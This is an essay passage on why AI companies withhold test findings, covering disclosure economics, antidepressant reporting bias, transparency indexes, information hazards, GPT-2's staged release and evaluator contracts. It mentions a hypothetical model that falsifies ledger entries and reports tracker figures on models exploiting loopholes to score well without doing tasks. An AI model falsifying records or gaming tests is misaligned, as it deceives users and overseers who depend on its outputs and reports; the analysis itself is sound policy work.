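### When publishing helps a rival

In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, everyone knows that the company has evidence, but publishing it costs the company money. For an AI company, most of this cost would come from what competitors learn. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* calls such information "proprietary", meaning that disclosing it reduces the present value of the firm's future cash flows.

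A company that publishes a result of v ends up with v − c, where c is the cost of publishing. Readers know that a silent company's result lies between 0 and the publication threshold t, so they estimate it at t/2. A company with a result of exactly t does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so t − c = t/2, and t = 2c. If publishing costs 0.1, the company withholds the worst 20% of its findings. If it costs 0.25, the company withholds half, and at 0.5 or more it publishes nothing.

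A company can stay silent about a result even when readers know it ran the test. Suppose c, the company's loss from disclosing, is 0.1. The result is 0.19, but readers assume it is 0.1. Disclosing would gain the company 0.09 and lose it 0.1, so it stays silent and accepts being underrated. A company that guards its secrets may therefore be hiding results that are not especially bad.

Both problems can occur together. With q = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the same kind of calculation gives a threshold of about 0.35, compared with 0.24 for the uncertainty alone and 0.2 for the cost alone. Proof that a test took place addresses the uncertainty, but lowering the cost of publishing it takes something else, such as a delay or a redaction. In the bookkeeping case, a rival could learn something from an explanation of why the model falsifies entries, but very little from the fact that it did so in 60 tasks out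 of 1,000, so competition is a decent reason to withhold only the explanation.

A company may also stay silent because it can't tell what results its readers would like, the subject of *Silence is Safest*. A model that refuses most medical questions might look safe to a regulator and useless to a hospital. If the company doesn't know which of them will be reading, it may prefer to leave out the refusal rate. A legal duty to publish doesn't remove this calculation either. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that firms facing penalties still weigh the costs and benefits of complying.

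### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Measuring selective disclosure requires a complete set of studies to compare with the published ones. For a 2008 study of antidepressants, Erick Turner and colleagues used the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must register with the FDA the trials they plan to rely on, and the agency sees the results even if no journal publishes them. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* points out that the FDA's review also leaves companies less room to manipulate the analysis. Turner's team found 74 trials in the files, with 12,564 patients, covering 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. They then looked for a publication of each trial by searching databases and asking the companies.

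The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive and the other 36 negative or questionable. According to *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review of such cases across medicine, 37 of the 38 positive trials had been published. Twenty-two of the other 36 had not, and 11 had been published in articles that conveyed a positive outcome. Readers could have recognised only the remaining three as negative or questionable.

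A doctor who had read all these articles would have known of 51 trials, of which 48, or 94%, seemed to show that the drug worked. In the FDA's files, the figure was 38 out of 74, or 51%. The published trials also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. Turner's team measured the effect size, which is how much more patients improved on the drug than on a placebo, relative to how much patients vary, and found that it was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. If the real advantage on a depression scale was 3 points, it would have looked like about 4 in the journals.

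The exaggeration varied by drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that switching from the published data to the FDA's shrank the estimated effect by 41% for nefazodone, but by only 10% for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 11% for a slow-release form of paroxetine. Every trial of fluoxetine and of that form of paroxetine had been published, so their effects must have shrunk because the journal articles presented the results more favourably than the FDA's reviewers did.

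A trial measures several things, and a company can mislead readers by leading with whichever came out best. Readers can catch this only if they know what the trial was meant to measure. The unraveling argument overlooks the problem because it assumes that a company can be silent but can't mislead. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* extended the comparison to 105 trials and found ten negative ones that journal articles presented as positive, because their authors left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. Nobody could have detected this without the FDA's reviews. In the larger set, 98% of the positive trials and 48% of the negative ones had reached a journal, so the gap was still large with 31 trials of newer drugs included.

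Companies can also hide a negative trial among many articles. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that 32 of the original 74 trials had no article to themselves, but 23 of those had contributed data to articles that combined several trials. Only 12% of the combined articles addressed whether the drug beat a placebo, which was the question the trials were run to answer. One duloxetine trial appeared in 44 articles. Its data were public in a sense, but a reader looking for that trial's result probably would not have found it. A passing mention in a long system card can have a similar effect.

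The antidepressant figures are strong evidence that the public record was badly skewed, but weaker evidence about who skewed it, since a company may have chosen not to submit a paper or a journal may have rejected it. A different way of selecting papers could also have exaggerated the results by a different amount, so the 32% figure should not be applied to AI.

### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

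No regulator keeps a record of every test that AI companies run. The best-known substitute is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which gives 13 companies one point for each of 100 pieces of information they disclose about their main model. Of the 100 pieces, 34 concern what goes into the model (such as data and computing power), 30 concern the model itself and its risks, and 36 concern how people use it after release.

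The team contacted 23 companies, and seven reported on themselves. For six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers searched public documents and had an AI agent search as well. Two members of the team scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then had a chance to object or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

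The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions. Writer followed with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66, and both sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic got 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. The image company Midjourney and xAI were last with 14 each.

For selective disclosure, the most interesting part is the difference between what companies publish about their models' abilities and what they publish about risks:

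| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, at the model's release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Overlap between its training data and its test questions | 0 |

Wan and colleagues attribute the gap to incentives, since capability scores help sell a model, while a published risk could help someone sue. That is plausible, and it fits the pattern we would expect if companies published what flatters them. But a company gets the point for risk tests only if it runs them before release and publishes the results. The other nine may have hidden bad results or may never have run the tests. The index can't resolve this uncertainty, which q represents.

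Companies disclose least about their training data and computing power. Wan and colleagues mention copyright lawsuits and competition as reasons, but they attribute much of the difference between companies to choice, because IBM scored every point in this part of the index while Midjourney and the French company Mistral scored none. IBM's score is limited evidence that other companies could choose the same, because IBM had little to lose. It put the total cost of its model at $10 million, and it advertises its openness to business customers. The companies thought to use the most computing power are also the most secretive about it, perhaps because disclosure would hurt them more. In Verrecchia's terms, c, the loss a company takes by disclosing, is small for IBM and may be large for OpenAI.

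### Did AI companies become more secretive in 2025?

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, close to the 2023 average of 37. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The researchers had changed the test, so these scores are not directly comparable with the previous year's as measures of openness. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, while 36 were revisions of old ones, often stricter, and 55 were new. In earlier years a company could earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation", which the researchers rightly decided was useless.

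Some of the evidence of decline doesn't depend on the new items. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the results page of the Stanford University centre behind the project, says that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. The list of companies had changed, however, and one that declined said its staff were too busy. Still, all nine companies that the team scored in both years wrote their own reports in 2024, and two of them, Anthropic and Mistral, didn't in 2025. On balance, companies seem to have become somewhat less open, though the scores can't show exactly how much.

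A company can also earn some points on the index without giving the reader the information. If a contract forbids the company to reveal something, it can usually earn the point by being clear about the contract. If a cloud provider has the energy figures, the company can earn the point by saying so and naming the provider. This is reasonable, since the reader at least learns where the information is, but a score of 95 doesn't mean that a company has disclosed 95% of what an outsider would want to know.

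A high score is also weak evidence that a company has disclosed any particular finding. The company with the bookkeeping problem could publish its other risk tests, earn the points, and leave out the ledger results. No item on the checklist would catch this, because a checklist covers only what its writers thought to include.

The index has had no successor so far. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still presented the December 2025 results as the latest, though companies had by then replaced the models the index covered several times. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns companies' published model documentation into trading cards, covers 28 models, all but one of them newer than those in the index. It puts the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, but a word count doesn't show what OpenAI left out.

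### What corporate researchers write about

Another approach is to compare the subjects that companies and universities publish papers on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit for its share of the authors.

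The team then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and harms, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. About 4% of the companies' papers dealt with any of these, compared with 6% of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of AI systems in everyday use, and they blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk.

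A difference of two percentage points is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the results vary by subject. Companies published 8 papers on misinformation and 9 on medicine, while universities published 53 on each. Universities published only a little over twice as many papers in total, so companies wrote much less about these subjects relative to their output. Part of the medical gap may exist without any suppression, because universities have medical schools and AI companies don't. On accuracy, which includes made-up facts and coding errors, companies published 24 papers and universities 28, so companies gave it about twice as much attention relative to their output. The two groups devoted nearly equal shares of their papers to persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour. Overall, safety and reliability made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers.

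Companies may publish plenty about faults they want to fix, such as inaccurate answers that annoy paying customers, and less about harms that fall mostly on people who aren't customers, such as misinformation. That would be a bias in what companies study as well as in what they release, and readers of the published papers can't tell the two apart.

The method probably missed some relevant work, because Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, where companies often report tests of persuasion, and didn't search Meta's website. Universities are also an imperfect comparison, because academics choose subjects for their own reasons and can't see companies' records of how people use their models. Strauss and colleagues' strongest point is that these records give companies the best evidence of what their products do to people. One would therefore expect companies to publish more on these subjects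 than universities do, but on most of them they publish less.

Companies' omissions also matter more than their number of papers suggests. Company papers in the sample averaged about 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers, so other researchers are more likely to build on them. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the number of published papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Competition could explain the fall, which would fit what DeepMind's scientists later told the Financial Times, but so could the laboratory's shift from pure research to building Google's Gemini models.

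### Gaps in the documents, and tests from outside

A missing subject is easier to spot in a document than a missing result. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) examined the public documentation for 14 popular image and video generators, looking for tests related to child safety. Only the documents for OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. Several widely used generators, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine, had no public model card at all. The paper rightly warns readers not to take missing documentation as proof that safeguards are missing, though a parent or regulator can't take it as proof that they exist either.

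Even companies that let anyone download their models withhold a lot of information about them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases of such models and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Without it, outsiders can test a model but can't check whether the test questions were in its training data.

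Several researchers have tried to make the documents harder to manipulate. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a common format that collects a model's published test results in one place and shows how completely its developer has reported them. It can only use published results, and it acknowledges that developers might present complete paperwork as proof of good testing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) would make a model's documentation agree with its licence and its rules of use, on the theory that a company would find it harder to give a consistent but partial account across all three. This might well deter false statements, but it would do less to prevent omissions, because a model card that leaves out the altered ledgers doesn't contradict anything in a licence.

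When a company doesn't publish a test result, outsiders can run the test themselves. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own tests, and the start-up Gray Swan set up its Frontier Hazard Tracker to bring independent results together. One of its tests measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls what it publishes, although it developed 12 new tests with Nvidia, whose own model did very badly on one of the tracker's measures.

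With results like these, it no longer matters much whether the developer ran the same test and didn't publish the result. Anyone can compare the tracker's figure with the developer's documentation and see whether the documentation omits something important. This works only for models that outsiders can use and faults they think to look for.

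## When a finding is dangerous: deciding to withhold it

Readers lose something whenever a company withholds a finding, but they would lose more if it published a few findings that somebody would use against them. Bostrom (2011) named this problem in *Information Hazards*, defining an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Corrections, the usual remedy for false information, don't help because the information is accurate.

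### How a true finding can do harm

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, separated the details of a discovery from the idea behind it. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard. The thought that splitting atoms could power a bomb is an idea hazard, because a skilled engineer who has the idea can work out the details. Redaction removes data but usually leaves the idea. If a company cuts the method from a paper but keeps the result, readers still learn that the result is achievable, which may be the most useful part for some of them.

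Even facts that are already public can become more dangerous when someone draws attention to them. A person who wants to do harm has to find an effective way among many, and a company that ranks its model's most dangerous abilities has done part of this search for them. Secrecy can attract attention too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A company that announces it has found something too dangerous to publish risks drawing attention to it in a similar way.

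The case for withholding rests largely on the fact that a company can publish a harmless finding later but can't take back a dangerous one. Suppose a company thinks there is a 95% chance that publishing a finding would do $2 million worth of good and a 5% chance that it would enable $100 million in fraud. The expected benefit is $1.9 million and the expected harm is $5 million, so the company should wait, even though the finding is very probably harmless.

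Bostrom wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it didn't exist, because ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. When the danger comes from partial information, the remedy may be to publish more.

### What decides whether attackers or defenders gain more

The same paper can help people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what determines which group gains more:

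| What to estimate | Publishing is safer if |
|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | They have it already or soon will |
| Could attackers use it? | They lack the skill, money or equipment |
| Would defenders get it anyway? | They wouldn't, so the paper tells them something new |
| How many people would work on a defence? | Many would start once they had read the paper |
| Is there a good defence? | A small change removes the weakness |
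| How easily does the defence spread? | One company can make the change for everyone |

The more harm a successful attack would do, the more it matters to get these estimates right.

An invented example shows how the estimates combine. Researchers discover that a customer-service chatbot used by many online shops gives a £5 voucher to any customer who says their birthday was ruined. A few customers already exploit this, collecting 20 undeserved vouchers a day between them. If the researchers say nothing, the shops will take 200 days to notice and will lose £20,000 (20 × 200 × £5). If the researchers publish, customers will claim 300 undeserved vouchers a day until the chatbot's maker changes the software. If that takes 10 days, the loss is £15,000, so publishing is slightly better than silence. If it takes 30 days, the loss is £45,000 and silence is better. The break-even point is a little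 over 13 days.

The researchers would do better to warn the maker privately and publish once the chatbot has stopped handing out vouchers. The shops then lose only £1,000 (20 × 10 × £5). People who find software flaws commonly do this, and it works because software companies can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI are harder to repair than software flaws. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no software update can fix. Biology has a similar problem with viruses that have no vaccine, and in nuclear engineering a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from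 an ordinary one. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks.

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not skilled enough to make it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls within it depends on what is released. A new insight helps experts who had almost reached it, code helps less skilled people, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train one. A company can therefore often publish a paper's main idea with less risk than its software.

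Researchers often defend publishing a finding by saying that another group will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers disregard this argument and consider what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule for setting policy, since otherwise five groups could each justify publishing by assuming that the other four will. It is less convincing when another group is about to publish regardless.

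They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They reasoned from examples rather than counting cases, and deliberately considered only one benefit of publication, protection against misuse. The conclusion applies best to research that teaches people how to do something, and less well to findings about a fault in a product. In the invented case of the model that altered ledgers, customers who learned of the fault could check their accounts the same afternoon, while an embezzler would gain little unless the paper also included the prompts that triggered the fault.

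### The most optimistic holder and the most nervous reviewer

Several laboratories may hold the same dangerous result, and each can publish it without asking the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that at least one of them is likely to publish even if they all mean well.

Suppose each holder has a probability p of wrongly judging the result safe. If N holders judge independently, the chance that all of them judge correctly is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.1, this is 10% with one holder, 41% with five and 65% with ten. In effect, the most optimistic holder decides for everyone. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, many people could have brought rabbits from England to Australia but hadn't. In 1859, a landowner named Thomas Austin brought a dozen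 or two because he thought a few could do little harm.

The same formula applies to a company that blocks too much, like the invented bookkeeping company, where four people each had a veto. When any one of five reviewers can block a paper, the most nervous reviewer decides the outcome. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of harmless papers, the company blocks 41% of them.

These five reviewers give excellent protection against dangerous papers. The company would publish one only if all five misjudged it, and if each does so independently 10% of the time, the chance is one in 100,000. How much the public loses depends on who else has the harmless findings they block. If five companies with the same rules all discover a harmless technique, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 99%. But only the company itself has the test records of its unreleased model, so if its reviewers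 object, nobody else can publish the finding. Strict vetoes are much easier to justify for general techniques than for findings about a company's own products.

All of these figures hold only if people make their mistakes independently, but they read the same literature, share the same worries and talk to each other. If five people always made the same mistakes, both 41% figures would fall to 10%, the rate for one person. If they judged alike in half of all cases and independently in the rest, the figures would be about 25%.

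Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the people who have the finding could decide by majority vote. With five independent voters who are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in fewer than 1% of cases, whether the finding is dangerous or harmless. A vote helps less when the voters' errors are correlated. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. Five employees who all own shares in the company are therefore poorly suited to vote on whether an embarrassing finding is dangerous. Voters must also find each other and discuss the finding, which may spread the information they are worried about.

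Researchers who hold the same finding but can't talk to each other can still correct for the problem. Before publishing, a researcher should consider why nobody else has, and require a larger estimated benefit if many others hold the finding. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a lone holder should publish whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With two holders, each should publish only if the estimated benefit is at least 0.54 times the typical error in their estimates. With four holders, the threshold rises to about 1 times that error.

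This advice would also have discouraged many people we now admire for acting alone, including whistleblowers. Bostrom and colleagues accept that it isn't clear their principle would have done more good than harm in the past, when people may have deferred too much to authority for other reasons. At a company whose reviewers already block most unwelcome papers, the advice would add to an already strong pressure to conform.

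### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it was worried about malicious uses and would release only a much smaller version. People feared a flood of fake product reviews, comments and news articles.

OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which argued the next day for release, also took a term from that field. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can use before the maker has had any time to repair it. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first objected that models like GPT-2 weren't dangerous. When his own team released one in full, he argued that they were, and that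 defenders therefore needed access.

OpenAI did not plan at first to release the model in stages. MIT Technology Review reported that it adopted the policy in May, three months after the announcement. It then released larger and larger versions (a model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts):

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
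| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019), OpenAI explained that the gaps between releases gave it time to study the risks and benefits. It let four research organisations analyse the full model before releasing it to the public.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University published their replica to show that a malicious actor could easily build one too, which they thought made partial release pointless. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy announced on Twitter that he would release a copy in defiance of OpenAI. He later changed his mind and argued in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, that somebody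 would eventually build a truly dangerous model and that researchers needed to have established habits of caution by then.

Some laboratories cooperated. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington chose staged releases of their own. OpenAI concluded that coordination was difficult but possible. It was difficult partly because laboratories had to talk candidly about secret systems and OpenAI often didn't know whom to contact.

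The studies did find reasons for concern. In research at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*, though a person had selected some of the samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but thought that a working system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If a website received 100,000 reviews, 1,000 of them fake, a detector that judged 95% of both kinds correctly would catch 950 fakes but wrongly accuse 4,950 honest reviewers.

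OpenAI released the full model in November anyway. Readers in another Cornell survey had rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the half-size version's 6.72, so releasing it seemed to add little danger. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, but conceded that it couldn't know of every threat and that motivated people could replicate such models without its help.

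OpenAI's worries may still have been justified, since nine months is a short time in which to look for misuse, and spammers' use of a model is hard to detect. But the replications are good evidence that withholding a model delays the release of similar ones by only months when other groups can afford to train them. The delay also hindered research. Shevlane points out in *The Artefacts of Intelligence* that the best description of a model is the model itself, so researchers who couldn't download GPT-2 couldn't fully check what OpenAI said about it.

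### MIRI's decision to keep most research private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studied how to make advanced AI safe, had already gone much further. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, which would usually require a specific benefit for safety. Soares feared that a better understanding of AI could also help people build powerful systems sooner. He also wanted researchers to be free to think without stopping to consider whether each idea would be safe to share.

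MIRI continued to publish some theoretical work. In December 2020 it reported that the main research it had been keeping private had largely failed and that it would look for other approaches. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research.

MIRI had no product to protect, so its policy shows that people sometimes withhold research because they sincerely believe it is dangerous. It is much harder to tell whether the policy prevented any harm. Ideas that didn't work for MIRI may not have been much use to anyone else. But other researchers couldn't examine the failed attempts, so they may repeat them, and nobody outside MIRI could check whether another team could have made an abandoned idea work.

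### A ladder between publishing and silence

OpenAI and MIRI each had to invent a policy. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a standard set of four levels, which he calls a disclosure ladder. Applied to the chatbot that gives away vouchers, they would look like this:

| Level | What the researchers release | The voucher trick |
|---|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, data where the law allows, tests and overall results | The whole paper, including the birthday story |
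| L1: public with redactions | The same, without the details that make misuse easier | The paper without the story |
| L2: controlled access | Sensitive material, only to vetted outsiders who agree to terms | The story, for the maker and a team that repeats the test |
| L3: delayed release | The finding's existence and the reason for the delay now, the material later | A notice now and the story after the repair |

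Researchers can combine the levels, for instance by publishing a redacted paper and giving the missing parts to vetted readers, as American government advisers proposed for two bird flu papers in 2011. Even at L3, the public learns that a finding exists and why its publication must be delayed.

Navaie proposes following the example of the pharmaceutical industry. Drug companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. An AI company could likewise keep its model's design secret and still publish the evidence for its safety claims.

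A committee would decide on each restriction. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert, though a company's own safety team could replace the expert in less important cases that involve trade secrets. The committee would have to write down:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
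- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce the danger
- which level of the ladder applies
- when, or under what conditions, someone will reconsider the decision.

If any of these is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. Its members would sign a public log entry with their own names. Anyone could challenge the decision. A new committee would then review it, and at least half of its members would have had no part in the original decision.

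The committee's error rates would depend heavily on its voting rule. The figures here assume that each of the three members misjudges 10% of dangerous findings and 10% of harmless ones and, as before, that they make their mistakes independently. If all three had to sign before the researchers could withhold anything, 27% of dangerous findings would be published. If any one member could impose a restriction, the committee would restrict 27% of harmless findings. With a majority vote, both figures would be about 3%.

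The public log also conflicts with Bostrom's warning that merely knowing something is possible can be dangerous. Navaie believes that a log can disclose a restriction and the basic reason for it without defeating the restriction's purpose. This seems right for most findings, since an attacker learns very little from "we have withheld some prompts". For the rare finding whose very existence must stay secret, the committee would have to make the entry very vague or give it to an outsider to keep sealed.

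Navaie describes his code as a proposal that still needs testing. He acknowledges that a laboratory that adopted it alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoid. To remedy this, he suggests that conferences, funders and regulators demand the same of everyone.

### When danger is a pretext

A company that withholds a finding because it is dangerous may also be keeping a design secret from its rivals or avoiding a bad headline. These motives can be hard to separate, as they were with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 through an online platform instead of letting people download it, which allowed the company to watch for misuse and cut off abusers, and also to charge customers. Both reasons were real, and we can't tell from the decision alone which one mattered more.

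Bostrom himself warned that policies to restrict information have often served special interests, and added that "Secrecy breeds corruption." His terminology could help a company hide its motives, because his list of information hazards includes the risk that a competitor will obtain a firm's intellectual property, and even an "embarrassment hazard". A company could truthfully use the term "information hazard" for a finding that endangered only the company. He also noted that convenient exceptions can weaken the habit of telling the truth, which is itself a hazard and perhaps the best argument against making them.

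Navaie's written reasons would make a pretext harder to maintain, because whoever writes them has to state who could misuse the finding and how. Suppose the company in the ledger case claimed its finding was too dangerous to publish. Its committee could plausibly write that a dishonest bookkeeper might use the trigger prompts to hide a theft, and that redacting them would prevent this. That would justify removing the prompts, but not hiding how often the model altered its entries.

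The company could still invent a danger to justify withholding a finding, so an independent reviewer has to read both the finding and the company's reasons. The reviewer needs enough expertise to judge the threat and must not depend on the company for future work. She wouldn't need permission to publish the finding, only to report totals, for example that she had examined 40 restrictions and considered 28 of them justified. The company could still keep trade secrets, but it would have to log them as trade secrets and could no longer cite public safety as the reason.

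Outsiders could use the review dates in the log for a cruder check that doesn't require access to the withheld findings. If a company releases most of these findings once their dates arrive, its earlier claims of danger become more believable. If it extends nearly every date and releases only a few findings, all of them flattering, outsiders have reason to doubt those claims.

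## What contracts let outside evaluators publish

An outside reviewer can check a company's reasons for withholding a finding only if the company lets her in. It normally has her sign a contract first, and the contract determines what she may tell the public afterwards. Most public argument concerns whether the developer can veto her report, but these contracts have other terms that can keep a finding from the public:

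| Clause | What the developer protects | What the public can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Staff time, and work unrelated to the test | Faults that nobody agreed to look for |
| Access | Designs, training methods, customers' data | Faults that show up only in internal records or long tests |
| Confidentiality | Trade secrets and dangerous details | The finding itself, if it concerns an unreleased model |
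| Approval or comment | A chance to correct errors | The whole report under approval, some of its bluntness under comment |
| Redaction categories | Particular secrets | The evidence behind a conclusion |
| Describing or contesting a redaction | Secrets that a description might reveal | Any sign that something is missing |
| Timing | Time to repair a fault | A warning that comes early enough to use |
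| Exit | Control over who works in its offices | The reason an evaluation stopped |
| Payment | Its budget and its choice of reviewer | Evaluators who can afford to lose the client |
| Retaliation | Freedom to choose its contractors | Findings that evaluators soften to stay welcome |

If a contract's scope clause limits what the evaluator can test narrowly enough, the developer may never need a veto over publication, because the evaluator is unlikely to find anything the developer would want to block.

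### Early tests under non-disclosure agreements

METR's staff tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023, when they were still part of the Alignment Research Center, and did similar work on Anthropic's Claude. METR corrected people who took these tests for audits, calling the work informal pilots and explaining that it was "all under NDA". METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release.

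OpenAI also didn't let the testers fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a particular task) and never gave them the version it released. Even with complete freedom to publish, they could only have described a somewhat weaker model than the one the public got.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe how widely evaluators' access to models still varies. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers. At the highest, they can inspect its internal workings and fine-tune it. The time they are given also varies. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

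A short test can miss a real fault. In the invented bookkeeping case, the model altered the accounts in 6% of tasks. An evaluator with time for only ten tasks would have about a 54% chance (0.94¹⁰) of seeing no altered accounts. With 50 tasks, that chance falls to about 5%. The evaluator with ten tasks would probably publish a reassuring report, even if the developer removed nothing from it.

Developers take a risk when they give outside evaluators access. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators can sometimes work out a model's size and design from detailed outputs, and that people who review several companies may accidentally carry know-how from one to another. They think companies can probably manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms.

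### OpenAI's contract terms in 2025

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked AI companies what their evaluators could publish. OpenAI answered that evaluators who tested a released model on their own could publish without approval. Publishing results from tests before the release required OpenAI's consent, and the company had the "final say" over what went into its system cards. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI chose answers that gave evaluators more freedom, including a commitment to publish an evaluator's report without redactions. But it preferred not to name its evaluators, so outsiders could not check with them whether it kept to those terms. xAI had commissioned no such tests of its model.

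That November, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). This was unusually open, since one of the excerpts makes the terms of the agreement confidential. Evaluators could use their work for non-commercial research if they disclosed no confidential information and submitted every publication to OpenAI for written approval. OpenAI said that it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The clause doesn't limit OpenAI's review to those grounds or set a deadline for a reply, so OpenAI could delay a report indefinitely without refusing it.

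The definition of "Confidential Information" covered OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and anything an evaluator created or discovered by using them. If an evaluator working under these terms caught an unreleased model altering a ledger, both the altered entry and the discovery would be confidential.

She might still not be free to publish after the model launches, because the definition also covers unreleased versions and snapshots, and evaluators often test early snapshots that are never released. She could repeat the test on the released model. But if engineers had fixed the fault by then, she would not find it, and the public would never learn how close the company had come to releasing a model that falsified accounts.

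Another excerpt ended most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. Two years is a long wait in this field; OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in the two years before it published the excerpts. The excerpts don't cover what an evaluator may say if OpenAI ends the work early. Because the contract's terms are confidential, she might not even be free to explain which rule kept her from speaking.

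### Redaction in place of approval

When a developer has a right of approval, it is hard to know why an evaluator hasn't published. She may have found nothing, or the developer may have blocked her report. Under a right of redaction, she can publish the report, but the developer can first remove parts of it.

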